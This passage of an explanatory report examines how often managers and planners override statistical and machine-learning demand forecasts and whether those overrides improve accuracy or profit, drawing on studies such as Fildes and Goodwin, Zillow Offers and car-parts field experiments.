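Companies can also change the indicator. A bakery that tracks both unmet demand and waste would notice if one improved while the other got worse. Putting a cost on each missed sale, as the newsvendor calculation does, goes further because it can lead the ordering software to hold more stock. But the bakery still needs to estimate how many sales it missed, so changing the objective without improving its records would not be enough.

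### How targets pull people's forecasts

People's forecasts also shift towards the indicators around them, sometimes upwards. Fahimnia and colleagues ran their laboratory experiment on service levels with 313 people in Australia and the Netherlands, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. The two service-level targets were 98.5%, which the retailers behind the data used, and 85%, the lowest the researchers had seen in the industry. Participants were more prone to over-forecast during sales promotions when the target was high.

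The researchers expected forecasters to consider whether a product spoils, since a high forecast for fresh food leads to waste, but found no compelling evidence that this made a difference. If forecasters were weighing the cost of a shortage against the cost of a surplus, spoilage should have mattered. Fahimnia and colleagues instead describe the target as a hidden anchor, a figure that shifts people's judgement towards it without their noticing. A target above 50% draws attention to the upper part of the range of possible demand. Participants in the experiments that first identified the effect showed it despite an incentive to minimise forecast error, so rewarding accuracy is unlikely to remove it.

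An upward bias can accidentally protect a company from the bakery's problem. A planner who habitually added 20 loaves to average sales would have kept stock at 120. If the company replaced her with a system trained to match recorded sales more accurately, the decline would begin.

The bias becomes expensive if planners enter a safe stock level as the forecast, as at the British retailer, and the software then adds its own margin. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin mention margins of two standard deviations in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?* With expected sales of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, a planner using that margin would enter 700, and software with the same rule would stock 900.

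Petropoulos and colleagues list the wish to match budgets or politically motivated targets set by senior managers among the four main reasons people adjust statistical forecasts. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. They cite a field study from 2000 that questioned whether accuracy was the forecasters' main objective, and a 2015 survey in which accuracy was generally the most important driver. Both could be right, since a planner can value accuracy and still be reluctant to give her director a forecast below budget.

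Suppose the budget assumes sales of 10,000 units but the planner expects 8,800. If she enters 10,000, the factory makes 1,200 units too many, and the sales director loses the warning that would have prompted a promotion or a smaller budget. Sales quotas can cause the opposite error, because a salesperson whose quota depends on the forecast has a reason to forecast too little and then beat the quota.

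Pressure can also come from outside the company. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who could override a model's recommendations on what shops should stock. They tended to give way to independent shop owners' preferences, and forecast quality suffered. According to the managers, these owners watched their cash more closely and saw the model as a ploy to sell them more. An owner who pays for the stock has different goals from the company that supplies it, so some of these overrides reflect a conflict of interest and would happen even if the model were perfect.

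### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, the American property website, announced in November 2021 that it would close Zillow Offers, which bought houses, did light repairs and resold them. Each offer depended on a forecast of what the house would sell for some months later. According to its letter to shareholders, Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

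Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecast error, telling shareholders that house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had anticipated. Two weeks earlier, Zillow had said it was pausing purchases because of a backlog of work on the homes it already had. The write-down is strong evidence that Zillow overpaid, but it does not show how good the model was, because the prices Zillow paid also reflected any changes the company made to the model's forecasts.

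News reports placed more emphasis on volume targets. The Wall Street Journal reported in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (2021) that the company had fallen behind its goals for buying homes and started a drive, known internally as Project Ketchup, to catch up. This resembles the pattern Kerr described, because Zillow pushed for more purchases when it wanted profitable ones.

Human changes to the prices are the most disputed part of the Zillow case. According to the Journal, the company limited its pricing staff's ability to challenge the algorithm's figures, which would have removed a check on offers that were too high. Shareholders who sued Zillow alleged that it also added increases, called overlays, to its models' prices. If both accounts are right, Zillow restricted overrides by staff who looked at individual houses and added overrides that applied to many houses at once.

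A company in this business can lose money even if its model is right on average. Suppose the model values half of all houses $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low, and owners know what their houses are worth. They accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. If it then raises every offer by $20,000 to meet a volume target, the owners who used to refuse now get a fair price and accept. The company buys twice as many houses, overpays by $40,000 on half of them, and loses twice as much in total.

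An outsider would need the model's forecast, the final offer and the resale price for every house to work out how much each cause contributed at Zillow. The quarterly results give only totals, which could have resulted from a bad forecast, a good forecast that managers raised to buy more houses, or a mixture of the two.

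## How often do managers override forecasts, and does accuracy improve?

The usual measure of whether an override helped is forecast value added (FVA), which is the error before a step in the forecasting process minus the error after it. A positive value means the step reduced the error. Suppose the baseline forecast is 600 units, a planner raises it to 650, and the company sells 580. The error grows from 20 units to 70, so the override has an FVA of 20 − 70 = −50 units.

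Michael Gilliland's book *The Business Forecasting Deal* (2010) brought the measure to wide attention, and companies including Intel and Nestlé have used it, as Doherty recounts in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (2024). Analysts apply it to every step, starting from a naive forecast such as last month's sales, so that they can also see whether the software is worth having. If last month's sales were 550 units, and a sales meeting later cut the planner's 650 to 630, the record looks like this:

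| Step | Forecast | Error when sales are 580 | FVA of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's sales | 550 | 30 | – |
| Software's baseline | 600 | 20 | +10 |
| Planner's override | 650 | 70 | −50 |
| Sales meeting | 630 | 50 | +20 |

The meeting scored positively because it corrected part of the planner's mistake, but the final forecast was still 30 units worse than the baseline. A company therefore needs to compare the final forecast with the baseline, as well as each step with the one before it.

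An override reduces the error only if it moves the forecast in the right direction and by less than twice the amount needed. If the baseline forecast is 600 and sales turn out to be 700, any override between 600 and 800 is more accurate. A planner who knows only that a promotion will raise sales can therefore overestimate its effect by 90% and still improve the forecast.

### How often people override forecasts

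In the four British companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied, people adjusted 75% of the statistical forecasts on average. The food manufacturer adjusted 91%. The retailer adjusted only 8%, but even that works out at roughly 520 changes per forecaster per week. The pharmaceutical company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of its managers' time.

Surveys also suggest that only a minority of forecasts are purely statistical. Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 149 forecasters, most of them American, and found that 25% of forecasts came from a statistical method alone, 25% from judgement alone and 50% from a combination. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, cites a 2015 survey with a similar share of combinations (55.6%) but a smaller share of judgement alone (15.6%).

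Forecasters' own accounts of how they use a forecasting system may not be reliable. In *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, Fildes and Goodwin followed forecasting at a pharmaceutical company over fifteen years, using interviews, observation and accuracy data. At the start, managers believed they were making extensive use of the company's forecasting system, but they produced most of their forecasts by overriding its statistical ones. The overrides took considerable effort and often made the forecasts less accurate, yet the practice continued for years before the company bought new software and revised its process.

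Managers could sincerely hold this belief because the final forecast came out of the system whether the software had calculated it or a manager had typed it in. Fildes and Goodwin distinguish between accepting a forecasting system and accepting its automatic forecasts. A convenient override function can make managers more willing to accept the system but less likely to accept its forecasts, because people like a system that lets them enter the number they prefer. A company where this happens has paid for advanced statistical software but uses it mainly to record its managers' guesses. It could detect the problem by counting how many final forecasts equal the baseline, but not by counting how many people log in.

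In an earlier survey that Fildes and Goodwin cite, only 44% of forecasters said they checked whether their interventions had improved accuracy. Nearly 64% said they documented their reasons, but when researchers looked inside companies, they found that many reasons were written in unintelligible shorthand and none were grouped into searchable categories.

### What overrides did to accuracy in four companies

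The four-company study covered more than 60,000 forecasts. Excluding the retailer, whose forecasters had never defined what their forecasts meant, adjustments reduced MAPE by an average of 3.6 percentage points. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the fuller journal account, also reports that adjustments increased average accuracy in three of the four companies.

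Much of the effort behind this modest gain was wasted. About a third of the adjustments changed the forecast by less than 10%, and the smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Some forecasters seemed to make tiny changes just to show they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings adjusted more of the forecasts they saw early on, then accepted the later ones once they felt they had done enough to justify the meeting.

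Large adjustments improved accuracy more than small ones. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that forecasters tend to make a large change only when they have reliable information, since senior managers may notice if it goes badly wrong.

Downward changes also did much better than upward ones. Outside the retailer, more than a third of upward changes were in the wrong direction, like the change from 600 to 650 when sales were 580. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so the forecasters probably did know something. But removing half of the wrong-direction increases would have improved accuracy by 7 percentage points, almost twice the gain from all the adjustments together. If the companies had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, the gain would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6.

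Fildes and Goodwin advise forecasters to raise a forecast only when they have better market information. They blame unhelpful upward changes on optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They do not recommend banning upward changes altogether, which would be unrealistic for most companies because they could run out of stock during promotions their software did not account for.

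MAPE's bias towards low forecasts explains part of the gap between upward and downward changes. If the baseline is 100 and a planner's 50-unit correction is exactly right, it removes an error of 33% when demand is 150 but 100% when demand is 50. The bias can't explain the whole gap, because upward changes also went in the wrong direction more often than downward ones, and whether a change goes in the wrong direction doesn't depend on the error measure.

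The baseline may also have been less accurate than it could have been. Forecasters at one company never used data more than three years old because "the trends were different", and some statistical methods used only the last six months of sales, which is too little to show a yearly pattern. Some of the 3.6 points may therefore have come from planners correcting errors that more data would have prevented.

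Other studies of individual companies differ on whether adjustments help overall. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews a series of papers, published between 1986 and 1992, on a British healthcare company where adjustments increased accuracy despite an optimistic bias. Managers there were good at identifying which statistical forecasts needed changing. By contrast, a 2009 study by Franses and Legerstee, which Fildes and Goodwin cite in their pharmaceutical case, found that 53.5% of adjusted forecasts were worse than the model's.

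### The same test for 147,000 forecasts

The best evidence on this disagreement comes from *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), which applies the same analysis to publicly available data on around 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. This makes the comparison fairer by removing differences that come only from how each study measured success, but the paper does not add a new sample of companies.

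Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias (the tendency to forecast too high or too low) for only slightly more than half of SKUs. The results varied greatly between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 version of the work, give ranges of 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in forecast value added (FVA) and 37.5% to 77.5% for improvements in bias. A study of a single company could therefore make planners' adjustments look much better or worse than they typically are.

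The share of SKUs that overrides improve does not measure how much accuracy a company gained. Suppose overrides improve the forecasts for 52 of 100 SKUs. If they reduce the error by 30 units on each of those and increase it by 10 on each of the other 48, total error falls by 1,080 units. If they reduce it by 10 on each of the 52 and increase it by 30 on each of the 48, total error rises by 920 units. Still, planners are supposed to intervene when they know something the system does not. If they usually had such knowledge when they intervened, the share ought to be well above half.

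The reanalysis confirmed that upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes typically improved them, particularly when they were large. Yet Fahimnia and colleagues report from the 2023 version that over 56% of forecasts were adjusted upwards, so people more often chose the riskier direction. In *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, an article for practitioners on six datasets, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023) add that smaller adjustments changed performance less, whether they improved or worsened it. The main argument against small adjustments is therefore that they take up planners' time.

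Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of private information, meaning relevant facts that the manager knows and the model has no data on. This is the most damaging finding for the usual defence of overrides. Forecasters seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk about the same research, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mention a large error in the previous forecast as one thing that prompts a change.

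Last period's error is a poor reason to adjust a forecast because most systems have already used it. In the iced tea example, the smoothing rule had already raised the forecast to 412 after a busy week. A planner who adds another 20 bottles because last week was busy counts that week twice. The street festival is a much better reason to adjust the forecast because the system had no data on it.

Research on promotions suggests that planners struggle even when they have relevant information. Fahimnia and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which promotional information of unclear value could harm accuracy, and a 2023 study in which forecasters relied on recent promotional uplifts and the current statistical forecast while sometimes ignoring important information about past promotions. Planners may still have private information, but its benefit can be hard to see. A planner might correctly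 adjust for a festival but lose the benefit by also reacting to last week's sales, and the records would show only the combined result.

Fildes and colleagues also found that a debiasing procedure, which corrects adjusted forecasts for people's systematic errors, improved performance. To illustrate the general idea, suppose planners have raised forecasts by an average of 100 units, but demand has exceeded the original forecasts by an average of only 40. The company can then keep 40% of each future increase. A forecast raised from 600 to 650 would be raised only to 620, and with sales of 580 the error would be 40 units instead of 70. If planners' increases had no connection with demand, the company would do best to ignore them.

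A correction like this depends on planners behaving as they did before. A planner who learns that the system keeps only 40% of her increase can enter one two and a half times as large and get the increase she originally wanted. The improvement in historical data is encouraging, but a live trial could produce a smaller one.

### When the baseline comes from machine learning

Many of these results come from a time when companies mostly used simpler statistical forecasts. A machine-learning system can use data on prices, promotions and the weather, which leaves the planner with less to add. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) tested this at a major European grocery retailer, using about 30 million forecasts of a product's daily sales in a single shop.

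Planners adjusted roughly 5% of the forecasts, or around 1.5 million. Only half of the adjustments improved the forecast, and on average the planners did not increase accuracy, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary by KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked. Large increases, such as doubling the system's figure, were common but often inaccurate. Decreases were rarer and more accurate.

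So the difference between upward and downward changes seems to persist with machine learning, but the rule that large changes improve accuracy no longer holds for increases. One likely reason is double counting, since planners tended to overcompensate for discounts and weather that the forecast already included. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 yoghurts a day and a discount raises sales by half. An older system that doesn't account for the discount forecasts 100, and a planner who adds 50% gets it right. A machine-learning system forecasts 150, and the same planner, with the same knowledge and habit, raises it to 225. Her FVA falls from +50 to −75.

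Price, freshness and discounts had the most influence on how often planners intervened. Planners paid more attention to very expensive products, which is reasonable if mistakes on those products cost more, but they don't gain information the system lacks just because a product is expensive. When planners did have such information, for example about a local event or a competitor's actions, their chance of improving the forecast rose to more than 70%. Walton College also lists supplier strikes as useful information. If overrides based on such information made up a fifth of the total and succeeded 70% of the time, the rest would have to succeed only 45% of the time to give an overall rate of 50%.

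The grocery study doesn't compare the machine-learning system with an older one at the same retailer, so it can't show how much of the result is due to machine learning. It may also make upward overrides look less accurate than they were if the researchers compared forecasts with recorded sales instead of demand, as may have happened in the bakery study.

In the randomised experiment described earlier, Revilla and colleagues let people intervene at none, two or all six of the forecasting steps. They compared the errors for established products with those for new products, launched less than six months before. They used new products as the high-uncertainty cases because these have little sales history.

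| Product and forecast horizon | No intervention | Two steps | All six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New, 13 weeks | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established, 2 weeks | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established, 13 weeks | 159% | 135% | 78% |

For established products, human intervention at two steps cut the two-week error by almost 40% compared with full automation. Intervention at all six steps cut the 13-week error by about half, but its effect on the two-week error was not statistically significant. More involvement is therefore not always better, even where some is useful. For new products, intervention at all six steps more than doubled the error at both horizons, while the small differences between two steps and full automation were not statistically significant.

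Revilla and colleagues argue that when a product has little history, people have trouble telling a real change in demand from random variation, while the system can draw on patterns in the rest of the company's products. With an established product, a forecaster has seen enough ordinary weeks to recognise an unusual one. Many managers would instead expect an experienced person to know more than a program about a product with no history.

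The experiment assigned products to forecasters at random, so the groups should be comparable. But the six-step group had just 269 products, and about 27% of all products were new, so that group would have had only around 70 new products. The analysis also covered only the last of the 50 weeks, which fell in April 2020. The 13-week forecasts for that week were made in January, the month of China's first pandemic lockdown. Under full automation, the 13-week error was, oddly, larger for established products than for new ones. The pandemic may partly explain this, and so may the error measure, which the paper defines less clearly for 13 weeks than for two. The size of the effects is therefore much less certain than the general conclusion that the value of intervention depends on the product and the horizon.

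Later research has not settled this. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people add accuracy in stable conditions with long horizons, but it studies whether scientific findings can be repeated and doesn't retest the result on demand forecasts. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) challenges the pessimistic view more. In its experiment, people who ordered stock with help from a language model improved on its recommendations. They often changed them immediately after a jump in demand, which resembles the reaction to recent sales that looks wasteful in the field data. They also noticed lost orders that the model sometimes missed, and they ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. These were orders, not forecasts, but the result suggests that reacting to recent events can help when the system is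 slow to detect them.

### Does forecast value added measure the right thing?

Doherty argues that companies should stop using FVA as a regular measure, though he accepts that it is useful once, as a reality check for overconfident planners. He favours automated forecasting, and his article began as a critique on the website of Lokad, which sells supply chain software, so he has a commercial interest in the debate.

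One of Doherty's objections is that FVA cannot distinguish insight from luck. Suppose a marketing manager raises the forecast for apples because of a new slogan, and sales go up. The slogan may have worked, or demand may have risen for an unrelated reason. Doherty concludes that there is no positive or negative value, "only lucky/unlucky tweaks".

Gilliland, whom Doherty quotes, advises measuring for long enough to be reasonably sure that the results are not due to chance. Doherty replies that no amount of data will confirm the reason behind an override. That is true, but a company doesn't always need the reason. A planner whose overrides help half the time in the long run has a 17% chance of improving at least seven forecasts out of ten, but a less than one in 20,000 chance of improving at least 70 out of 100. A planner who improves 70 out of 100 probably has some skill, even if nobody can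 say what it is. This calculation assumes that the overrides are independent. If a planner changed the forecasts for 100 kinds of ice cream because of one guess about the weather, the company would have tested only that guess.

Fildes and Goodwin recommend that companies record the reason for every adjustment and review large errors afterwards. If a planner raises the iced tea forecast for five festivals in a row and sales rise each time, the company has evidence that festivals increase iced tea sales and could later add them to the model.

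A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. When a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650, the shops receive more stock and may display it more prominently, and sales may reach 640 for that reason alone. Her override then appears to reduce the error from 40 to 10 under FVA, although the baseline would have been accurate if she had left it alone. This is harder to correct for than luck, because more data would repeat the same mistake. To measure the effect of overrides properly, the company would have to withhold some at random and compare the results.

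Doherty also points to the M5 competition, in which teams forecast Walmart's sales from historical data. All 50 of the best methods used machine learning, and the winner was a student with little forecasting experience. He takes this as a reason to spend money on models instead of on collecting overrides. But the competition compared methods with each other and did not test what a planner with local knowledge could add to the best one. In the grocery study, which is closer to that question, planners did not improve accuracy on average, but they usually did when they had information the system lacked.

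A negative forecast value added (FVA) doesn't always mean that the company should remove the planner. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (van Hove, 2024) cites research by Brau and colleagues in which forecasts were more accurate when people made adjustments and a machine then corrected the bias in them. For example, if a planner's increases are always twice as large as they should be, her error is the same size as the model's and her FVA is zero. Her changes still contain useful information, because the company could halve them and get a perfect forecast.

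Doherty is most convincing when he says that FVA rewards accuracy without regard to money. Suppose a shortage costs 6 per unit and a surplus costs 2, and the company stocks exactly what it forecasts. The baseline is 600 in each of two weeks, and a planner raises it to 650 both times. Demand is 580 in one week and 700 in the other:

| Demand | Error at 600 | Error at 650 | FVA | Cost at 600 | Cost at 650 |
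|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 20 | 70 | −50 | 40 | 140 |
| 700 | 100 | 50 | +50 | 600 | 300 |
| Both weeks | 120 | 120 | 0 | 640 | 440 |

Her overrides have a total FVA of zero but save the company 200. Letting merchants override forecast inputs raised profitability by 4.92% on average in the spare-parts chain studied in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, so a company that uses only FVA could easily ban overrides that make it money. The remedy is to keep comparing forecasts before and after each step, but to measure cost as well as error.

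## Do overrides raise profit, and for which products?

Two large field experiments with car parts compared profits with and without overrides. Overrides lowered profit by 5.77% in one and raised it by 4.92% in the other.

### Two experiments with car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, worked with a retailer of replacement car parts. Its merchants are head-office buyers who decide what each shop stocks. Most parts fit only one model of car, and a customer whose car has broken down will not wait for a delivery. But demand for each part is so low that shops in this trade take about a year to sell their stock.

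The retailer built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each shop from local car registrations, the weather and the part's sales history. The tool flagged weak sellers for removal, and merchants vetoed more than half of these removals. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports a 12-month test of the vetoes on more than 30,000 products. The researchers chose at random which shops would follow the vetoes and which would ignore them. The shops that followed them were 5.77% less profitable. The vetoes raised profit by more than 23% on growth-stage products, which are new to the market, but lost money on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

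In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants intervene one step earlier, by changing the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm then used. The experiment covered 17,476 SKUs from 96 suppliers and involved 24 merchants, or about 730 SKUs per merchant. On average, the merchants' review added a product to about five shops and removed it from about 21.

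This experiment compared products instead of shops. For some products the algorithm used its own forecast, and for the rest it used the merchants' version. The two groups were similar in profit margin, stock levels, supplier size and share of new products. The largest difference was in markup, and it fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
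|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The decision to remove a part | The demand forecast |
| What the researchers compared | Shops | Products |
| Number of products | More than 30,000 | 17,476 |
| Effect of overrides on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| New products | Gain of more than 23% | Strong gain |
| Established products | Loss | Gain on high-margin products |

The 2025 profit gain from overrides remained when the researchers assumed higher or lower costs of holding stock, and when they limited the most extreme results. It also remained when they left out items with no sales, which removed about 90% of the observations.

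### Why the results differ

A different mix of new and established products does not explain the different results. Only 521 of the 17,476 products (3%) in the 2025 experiment were new, too few to account for the overall gain. Overrides in that experiment also raised profit on high-margin established products, whereas the 2020 vetoes lost money on established products as a group.

A better explanation is that the merchants were reviewing different products. The 2020 tool flagged only weak sellers, so merchants could only rescue products with poor records. In 2025 merchants also reviewed the retailer's best earners, and most of the gain came from those. Overrides in part of the lower range lost money, as the vetoes had. Merchants may therefore add value on important products and lose money when they defend unimportant ones, which would make the two results consistent. The 2025 breakdown by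 margin supports this, but a proper test would need to let merchants veto removals of strong products too.

The form of the override could also matter. A veto settles whether a part is kept, whereas a changed forecast is only an input to the algorithm's decision. Suppose a part must sell at least two units a year to stay on the shelf, and the algorithm expects it to sell one. A merchant who vetoes the removal keeps the part. If the merchant instead raises the forecast by 17%, about the average change for high-margin established products in 2025, the forecast becomes 1.17 and the algorithm still removes the part. A merchant who can only change the forecast must disagree strongly with the algorithm to change the outcome, so weakly held opinions would do less damage. Neither experiment can test this explanation, because neither gave merchants both kinds of override. Testing it would take one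 experiment with three groups of products: one with vetoes, one with forecast changes and one with no intervention.

Merchants may also have become more careful between the experiments, or the algorithm may have changed. The data cannot rule out either possibility because the two arrangements never ran at the same time.

### When does a change reduce the error?

The 2025 paper works out how much a merchant has to know before a change makes forecasts more accurate. Let e be the model's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let c be the merchant's change. The error after the change is e + c. The variance of this error, which measures how widely it scatters, is

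variance of (e + c) = variance of e + variance of c + 2 × covariance of e and c.

Covariance measures how two quantities move together. Here it is negative if merchants tend to lower the forecasts that are too high and raise the ones that are too low. The change reduces the variance of the error only if the last two terms add up to less than zero, which means

covariance of e and c < −½ × variance of c.

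This condition is hard to meet because the changes themselves add variance. Suppose a model's forecast is always 20 units too high or 20 too low, with equal chance, and a merchant always changes it by 20 units. The variance of her changes is 400, so the covariance must be below −200. If she picks the right direction 70% of the time, the covariance is 0.7 × (−400) + 0.3 × 400 = −160, so she makes the forecasts worse even though she is usually right about the direction. To improve them, she would have to be right more than 75% of the time. If she changed the forecast by only 10 units, she would have to be right more than 62.5% of the time, so a merchant who is unsure should make smaller changes.

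The merchants in the experiment easily met the condition. Their changes had a variance of 2,361.16, so the covariance had to be below −1,180.58. It was −2,064.82. The net effect on the variance of the error was

2,361.16 − 2 × 2,064.82 = −1,768.48.

The merchants' average change was only 0.32 units, so they didn't improve accuracy by correcting a model that consistently forecast too high or too low, which would have required no private information. They must have raised some forecasts and lowered others, knowing to some extent which were too low and which were too high.

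The same figures show that the merchants' changes were, on the whole, close to the right size. If the company had kept only a share k of every change, the effect on the variance would have been k² × 2,361.16 − 2k × 2,064.82. This is lowest when k is about 0.87, where it is −1,806, only 2% better than keeping the changes in full.

But variance gives most weight to the largest errors, so a few good changes to fast-selling parts could outweigh thousands of pointless ones. The covariance may also overstate the merchants' skill if the researchers measured demand by sales, since a higher forecast can itself raise sales. The profit comparison avoids this problem because it uses a separate group of products whose forecasts nobody changed.

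### Which products gained

The gain was concentrated in a small part of the range. The researchers ranked products by gross margin, which they defined as the previous year's unit sales multiplied by the margin on each unit. A product therefore ranks high if it earns a lot in total, even if each sale earns little. The last column is each group's share of the net gain from overrides:

| Rank by gross margin | Share of previous year's gross margin | Share of the gain from overrides |
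|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 61.7% | 66.2% |
| Second tenth | 21.0% | 31.1% |
| Third tenth | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| Fourth to sixth tenths | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Seventh to ninth tenths | 2.5% | −9.7% |
| Bottom tenth | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The top tenth of products produced about two-thirds of the gain, but they had also earned 62% of the gross margin. A given percentage improvement is worth more on a product that earns more, so the large share of the gain doesn't mean that merchants were much better at judging these products than others.

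The amount of money involved explains the losses less well. The seventh to ninth tenths earned only 2.5% of the gross margin, yet overrides there erased almost a tenth of the net gain. The evidence of a loss is strong for the seventh and eighth tenths and weaker for the ninth. The effect was too small to distinguish from zero in the fourth to sixth tenths and in the bottom tenth.

Merchants overrode forecasts almost as often where this did not raise profit. Among established products, they overrode 82% of the high-margin half and 79% of the low-margin half. Their changes were somewhat larger for the high-margin products, averaging 17% against 13%. If the company had let merchants change only the top 30%, it would have kept the whole gain, avoided the losses and spared merchants most of the work. It could apply this rule in advance because the rule is based on the previous year's figures.

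New products would need a separate rule, since they may not have sold enough in the previous year to rank high. They benefited most from overrides. Merchants' changes cut the mean squared error on new products by 61%, from 5.98 to 2.35 (adjusted for the number of shops). For established products the error barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.25. The extra profit from overriding a new product instead of an established one was about 18 times the extra profit from overriding a high-margin product instead of a low-margin one. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper's group averages imply that the automated group contained only about 15% of products, and so only about 90 new ones.

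George Mason University explains well what merchants know about new parts. While a car is under warranty, dealers repair it with parts from the original manufacturers, so these suppliers can see what people are buying long before the retailer has much sales history. The algorithm doesn't have this information, but merchants can ask the suppliers for it, and they confirmed in interviews that they often do. The 2025 results fit this explanation, because overrides raised profit more on products from large suppliers, which presumably know more about the market.

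It may also explain why Revilla and colleagues found human intervention least likely to help with short-term forecasts under high uncertainty, which in their experiment meant new consumer goods. A newly launched shampoo has no sales history anywhere, whereas a car part that is new to the retailer may already have sold through dealers for years. Models forecast new products less well, but people improve on those forecasts only if they can find information the model doesn't have.

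### How accuracy and profit can part

Accuracy on established products hardly changed in the 2025 experiment, but profit did. The average hides two opposite effects. Overrides reduced the squared error on high-margin established products by 0.55 and increased it on low-margin ones by 0.53. These almost cancel out in an average that counts every product equally. They do not cancel out in money, because high-margin products earn far more. (Neither effect is statistically significant at the 5% level by itself, but the difference between them is.)

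Overrides also raised profit more for large suppliers' products than for small suppliers', but the improvement in accuracy was about the same for both and not statistically significant for either. A company that judged its merchants on accuracy would have had no reason to direct them to the large suppliers' products.

A forecast affects profit only if it changes a decision. Suppose a shop stocks a part when it expects to sell at least two a year. The model forecasts 1.8, a merchant raises this to 2.6, and customers want two. The merchant's error is 0.6, three times the model's, but her override leads the shop to stock the part and make both sales. Now suppose the model forecasts five, the merchant raises it to eight, and customers want eight. If the shop keeps one unit on the shelf and replaces it after every sale, it does the same with either forecast, so her override adds no profit even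 though her forecast is perfect.

In other systems, small changes to a forecast have large effects. *The effects of integrating management judgement into OUT levels* (Syntetos, Kholidasari and Naim, 2016) describes the European spare-parts operation of an electronics manufacturer. For its most important parts, the company multiplies the average weekly forecast by 19 to get a target stock level. The 19 weeks consist of nine for delivery, eight of safety stock and two between orders. If a planner raises the forecast from three units a week to four, the target rises from 57 units to 76. If that increase is unnecessary, the target is 19 units too high whether the part is a screw or a circuit board, but the extra circuit boards cost much more.

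### Managers' discretion at a car-parts retailer

Choi, Forker and colleagues (2022), in *Human in the Loop*, studied similar decisions using a car-parts retailer's records rather than an experiment. The retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average shop has room for about 25,000. A model picks the parts most likely to sell in each shop, and a handful of managers can override its choices for thousands of shops.

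In a study reported in FM magazine, managers overrode 48% of the model's recommendations in one product category. They made the right decision in 53% of all cases. In about 10% they failed to intervene when they could have improved on the model, and in 38% they overrode it when they probably should not have.

The article concludes that discretion is valuable, but these figures suggest it made decisions worse in this category. If 38 of every 48 overrides were needless, only about one in five was justified. A company that accepted every recommendation would have been right about 80% of the time instead of 53%, assuming the model was correct whenever an override was needless.

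The standard for a good override may be unfair to managers, though. AICPA & CIMA's *AI or human decisions* (2024), a summary by the accounting body that commissioned the research, describes a good override as one that anticipated a change in the model's estimate of a part's chance of selling. Managers therefore got credit only if the model's estimate later shifted to match their judgment. The measure also leaves out how much money each decision made or lost.

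Managers improved decisions when a part had little sales history or volatile demand, because they were better than the model at anticipating changes in the part's chance of selling. But they overrode the model only slightly more often in these cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, so if managers overrode 48% of recommendations for the older part, they would override about 50% for the new one. The odds were 5.7% higher for parts with volatile demand, which would raise 48% to about 49%.

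Generalists such as sales managers made better overrides than specialists whose main job was planning stock. Tenure, seniority and competence made no difference. AICPA & CIMA attribute the generalists' advantage to their contact with the independent owners of some shops, who know things about local demand that the model doesn't include.

Those owners also put pressure on managers, as described in the discussion of targets. Managers overrode recommendations equally often for independent and company-owned shops, but 37% of their overrides for independent shops were downward, meaning that they refused a part the model recommended stocking, compared with 7% for company-owned shops. Many of the parts they refused for independent shops would probably have sold. The researchers suggest selling on consignment, where the owner pays for a part only after a customer buys it. The owner then doesn't have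 to tie up cash in stock, and the manager can keep asking about local demand without facing the same pressure.

### Are these studies of the same company?

Both Kesavan experiments may well have been at the same company. Neither paper names the retailer, but George Mason University wrote in 2021 that Kesavan and Kushwaha were working on further experiments with the same retailer. The published record of *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* lists automotive spare parts among its keywords. If it was the same company, differences between retailers cannot explain why overrides lost money in one experiment and made money in the other, and the choice of products and the form of the override become more likely explanations.

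Choi and colleagues also studied a large US car-parts retailer where head office can override a model's stocking decisions. It's unclear whether this is the same company or a competitor, since George Mason University mentions hundreds of shops and Choi and colleagues mention thousands.

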